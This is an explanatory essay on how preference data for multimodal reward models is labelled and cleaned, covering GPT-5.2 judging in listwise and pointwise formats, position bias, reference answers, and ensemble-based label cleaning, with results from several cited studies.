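GPT-5.2 marks each answer from 0 to 10 on accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. It also decides how much each criterion matters for the question, using weights that add up to 1. With w for the weight and s for the mark on criterion m, the score of answer i is

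$$S_i = \sum_{m=1}^{6} w_i^m s_i^m$$

If GPT-5.2 sets the weights separately in each call, as its prompt implies, an answer's score can change while its marks stay the same. Suppose only accuracy and completeness matter, and an answer gets 10 for accuracy and 4 for completeness. Its score is 7.6 if accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and completeness 0.4, but 6.4 if the weights are reversed.

The four answers about bicycles show how the filter works. The scores are invented.

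| Answer | Scored together | Scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| A: three, and the blue one on the left has a basket | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| B: three | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| C: three, and the green one in the middle has a basket | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| D: two, and neither has a basket | 2.0 | 2.3 |

In both formats, A scores higher than the other three answers, and B and C score higher than D, so the filter keeps those five pairs. When GPT-5.2 scores the answers together, it rates the false answer C 0.4 above the incomplete answer B, perhaps because of C's place in the list. When it scores them separately, it rates B 1.8 above C. The filter drops this pair, although the separate scores were right and the pair could have taught the model that leaving something out is better than making it up. The filter also has no minimum gap, so it keeps a pair even if one answer leads by only 0.01 in both formats.

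### Keeping the writer's style out of the labels

In step 2, one model writes all the answers to a prompt. If strong models write most of the chosen answers and weak models most of the rejected ones, a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer without checking the answer against the image.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, measured how easily a model can do this with text. They trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier separated them almost perfectly when GPT-4o had written the chosen answers and the model in training had written the rejected ones. When the model in training had written both, and a reward model had picked the better one, the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped much more. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss also fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which suggests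 the model had found an easy cue.

In multimodal data, such cues can make the image almost unnecessary. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on each of three datasets, with and without the images, and tested them on other pairs from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Trained and tested with images | Trained and tested without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
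| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

Reward models trained with the images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset but only 68.1% on the other two. The most extreme case was POVID, whose developers made the rejected answers by inserting false details into correct ones. The reward model trained on it seems to have learned to detect these insertions. It was perfectly accurate on POVID but worse than chance on one of the other datasets. Answer length explains only part of the problem, because text-only models remained very accurate when chosen and rejected answers were equally long. Li, Wen and colleagues gave more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model got wrong, which raised average accuracy on other datasets to 78.5%.

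Drawing every answer from one model should remove many of these cues, but step 4 of the DT2IT-MRM pipeline brings some back. When all the original answers are bad, the better answer comes from a different model. Zhang and colleagues vary that model so that no single style marks the good answers. Answers about a noisy image may also be recognizable from their wording, such as remarks about poor picture quality. Training a reward model on these pairs without the images would show how many labels it can predict from the text alone, but the paper reports no such test.

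### What a reference answer adds

Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge that cannot answer a question cannot reliably assess other answers to it, so GPT-5.2 gets the reference answer in both formats. The prompt includes a warning that the reference may contain errors and an instruction for GPT-5.2 to write its own complete answer before scoring. Writing an answer first carries a risk. When Zou and colleagues tried something similar, GPT-4o rejected true details that its own answer had left out.

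Reference answers have drawbacks too. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) tested whether judges could detect unsafe answers. With a reference answer, GPT-4o caught 70% of them instead of 34%, and Gemini caught 48% instead of 32%, but false alarms also increased. GPT-4o, unlike Gemini, also began to mark down safe answers for being short, such as a curt "no", because the references were more detailed. In a preference dataset, this bias would favour long answers in both formats, so requiring the formats to agree would not remove it.

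*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for text questions. Judges without references score wrong answers too high, while judges that rely only on references mark down correct answers that the references omit. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which a judge instructed to follow the reference relies on its own knowledge instead. The DT2IT-MRM experiments include no run without reference answers, so the effect of those answers on the final result is unknown.

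### What the second format added

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on each stage's data and tested it on the same three benchmarks. Overall accuracy counts all 6,128 test pairs equally.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise scores | 355,000 | 74.7% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| With more varied answers | 405,000 | 75.6% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 76.9% |
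| After the pointwise filter | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 78.7% |

The filter removed 17% of the pairs and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 110 test pairs. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, which makes a fluke less likely, but the paper reports only one result for each dataset, and results can vary between training runs.

The dataset's smaller size alone is unlikely to have helped. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on random samples of the filtered pairs and got 77.5% with 50,000 pairs, 78.5% with 83,000 and 78.9% with 317,000, compared with 78.7% for the full filtered set. Removing pairs at random therefore either made little difference or lowered the score. The sample of 50,000 filtered pairs also scored higher than all 405,000 unfiltered pairs, which is the best evidence that the filter improved the average quality of the labels.

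### Position bias, or any second opinion?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to less position bias and the removal of unreliable pairs. Removing unreliable pairs almost certainly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing position bias. GPT-5.2 might have changed some of its verdicts even if it had scored the same list again.

Almost any second opinion can help, as a rough calculation shows. If every pair has a better answer and neither format gives ties, then one format was right and the other wrong in each of the 68,000 discarded pairs. If each format was right in half of those pairs, the filter removed 34,000 wrong listwise labels and 34,000 correct ones. If 15% of the original 405,000 labels were wrong, or about 61,000, then about 27,000 wrong labels would remain among the 337,000 that were kept, which is 8%. The error rate would fall by almost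 half whether the disagreements came from position bias, randomness or different weights for the criteria.

To find the cause, a developer could compare three kinds of second pass on the same answers:

| Second pass | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| Same list, same order | Randomness |
| Same list, different order | Randomness and position bias |
| Each answer alone | Randomness, position bias and the influence of the other answers |

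Each version should keep the same number of pairs, so that the effect of a stricter filter isn't mistaken for the effect of a better format. If repeating the same list also led to 78.7%, removing position bias would have added nothing. If reordering the list did clearly better than repeating it, position bias would be a good explanation. If only separate scoring reached 78.7%, the more likely cause would be the influence of the other answers, which Chang and colleagues found in listwise judging.

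Two further comparisons would need no new judging. One is to train on the separate scores alone, which may be good enough to make the listwise scores unnecessary. The other is to check whether listwise winners stood in certain positions more often in discarded pairs than in surviving pairs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measures position bias directly for pairs of images by subtracting a judge's accuracy in the reversed order from its accuracy in the original. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for GPT-5.2.

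The answer affects how many calls labelling takes. With four responses, scoring each one alone takes four extra calls, while scoring a reordered list takes one. If randomness were the main problem, a developer could also use a single format, as Yu, Hong and colleagues did when they scored each response three times and took the median.

### The comparison with VLFeedback

Zhang and colleagues also compared their filtered pairs with four existing datasets, using the same number of pairs from each side.

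| Existing dataset | Pairs | Overall accuracy, existing data | Overall accuracy, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| MMPR | 337,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

The overall lead over VLFeedback was 6.2 points. The gap was widest on VL-RewardBench, at 77.9% against VLFeedback's 63.4%. It was smaller on Multimodal RewardBench, at 79.1% against 74.9%, but that benchmark contributed about as much to the overall lead because it has nearly four times as many pairs. VLFeedback was ahead by 1.2 points on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a difference of only two of the 170 items.

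This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring two formats to agree. VLFeedback's labels came from GPT-4V, a much older judge, which had no reference answers and assessed answers from a mixture of models. The prompts differ too. Even before the filter, GPT-5.2's listwise scores gave 76.1%, 3.4 points above VLFeedback. Both datasets were listwise at that stage, so more than half of the lead must come from something other than the agreement filter. A fair test would have GPT-5.2 score VLFeedback's answers together and one at a time, then compare reward models trained with and without the filter.

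### Cleaning older datasets

Zhang and colleagues then added pairs from five existing datasets, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. They cleaned these pairs in three steps, starting with a method from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. It has M reward models score both answers in a pair and averages the gaps between the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r:

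$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[r_m(y_c) - r_m(y_r)\right]$$

A negative average gap means that the reward models, on average, score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. If three models give gaps of −2, −1 and 0.5, the average is −0.83, so the label is suspect.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on a set of human labels for text, then averaged how much higher the models scored the preferred response than the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. To check the measure, they had GPT-4 relabel some pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing the labels on the lowest fifth of the training data made those pairs useful. A reward model learned almost nothing from the pairs near zero.

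The full cleaning process for DT2IT-MRM works like this:

1. Several reward models vote. Among pairs with a negative average, the label changes for the half with the lowest values.
2. The latest version of DT2IT-MRM scores each pair. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays.
3. Several multimodal models compare the answers in the remaining pairs, each in both orders. The majority decides the label, and a tied vote removes the pair.

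After adding the cleaned pairs, the researchers retrained the reward model, used it to repeat steps 2 and 3 on the whole collection, and trained again. They ran this cycle twice.

| Training data | Pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| New data and five uncleaned datasets | 942,000 | 75.5% |
| New data and three datasets, after cleaning | 869,000 | 80.0% |
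| New data and five datasets, after cleaning | 929,000 | 80.5% |

(The new data here include 133,000 pairs made from people's choices between generated images. Each question shows two images, and the chosen and rejected answers state which is better.)

Doubling the data without cleaning it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points when the data was cleaned. The cleaned collection is only 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncleaned one, so most of the benefit probably came from changing labels. The uncleaned data did best on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with 92.9% against 89.4%, perhaps because the benchmark's developers also made one of the five datasets. A pair passes step 2 unexamined if DT2IT-MRM's judgement matches its label. Since DT2IT-MRM was trained partly on GPT-5.2's labels, the cleaning can spread GPT-5.2's preferences to older data.

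Reversing suspect labels is riskier than removing the pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four text datasets. The most reliable method removed a pair when more than half of six reward models disagreed with its label. It gave the highest average score on all four datasets and beat removal by a single GPT-4o judge on each. Reversing the same labels usually did worse. On the safety dataset, the trained model scored 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after removal and 3.2 after reversal. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from another dataset and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting. Neither answer to such a prompt deserves to be preferred, so reversing the label cannot help.

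A reward model assigned these scores, and it may favour data that other reward models picked. On the safety dataset, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected lowered the score to 3.3, but removing a larger set that included those pairs raised it to 8.5. Variation between training runs may explain some of that difference.

### Agreement between judges

A developer can also keep one format and require several judges to agree. In *Learning What Matters* (April 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues combined 414,200 pairs from seven multimodal datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels. Three large open models compared the two answers in each pair, first on three skills that the question required, such as locating or counting objects, and then overall. The team kept a pair only if all three models agreed with the original label, which left 321,300 pairs (77.6%).

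GPT-5.2's two formats may share that model's preferences, and using three models gives some protection against this. But all three judges worked pairwise, and the prompt put the answers in a random order, with no second call in the reverse order. Position bias could therefore still lead a judge to reject a correct label.

The share of surviving pairs doesn't measure how many bad labels the filter caught. If every original label had been correct and each judge had independently agreed with 92% of them, 78% of the pairs would have survived and the filter would have discarded only correct labels. Chen, Huang and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so the effect of their filter is unknown. They acknowledge that the surviving labels may reflect the judges' biases.

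Agreement between AI judges can add very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a text study, used the combined verdicts of several language models to filter preference pairs. This raised a reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar pairs with human labels improved their results by 0.9 points. DT2IT-MRM's reference answers may have helped in the same way, by giving GPT-5.2 something other than its own judgement to check against.

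### What agreement filters discard

An agreement filter removes correct labels along with wrong ones, especially when the decision is hard. Position bias, for example, can reverse a verdict only if the difference the judge detects between the answers is small enough. The remaining pairs are therefore likely to be easier on average than the original set. Their labels are more reliable, but a reward model also needs to learn from close decisions.

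*CE-RM* (2026) made the opposite choice. A small model scored the answers in a text dataset of about 80,000 pairs several times, and *CE-RM* kept the roughly 29,000 pairs on which the scores matched the label at most 60% of the time, because the model still had to learn these. This works only if the labels are trustworthy, since wrongly labelled pairs also look hard. Liu and colleagues reused discarded pairs by reversing their labels and adding them back to the training set, which raised their best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

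The filter may also remove many more pairs from some subjects than from others. In the data from Chen, Huang and colleagues, judgements about recognising celebrities and other attributes ended in a tie 44.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% for geometry. The loss will be uneven if ties on one skill often lead to disagreement overall.

Errors that both formats share make up a larger share of the labels after filtering. For example, if a preference for long answers made GPT-5.2 wrong in both formats on 10% of the original 405,000 labels, all 40,500 errors would pass the filter. They would then make up 12% of the remaining 337,000 labels.

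Yeh and Li point out that without known correct labels, nobody can count how many good pairs a cleaning method discards. A developer could estimate the number by having people label a few hundred discarded pairs without seeing the AI's verdicts. If people agreed with GPT-5.2's pointwise labels on most of them, it would be better to keep the discarded pairs and use those labels. If people were also split, there would be little reason to keep the pairs.
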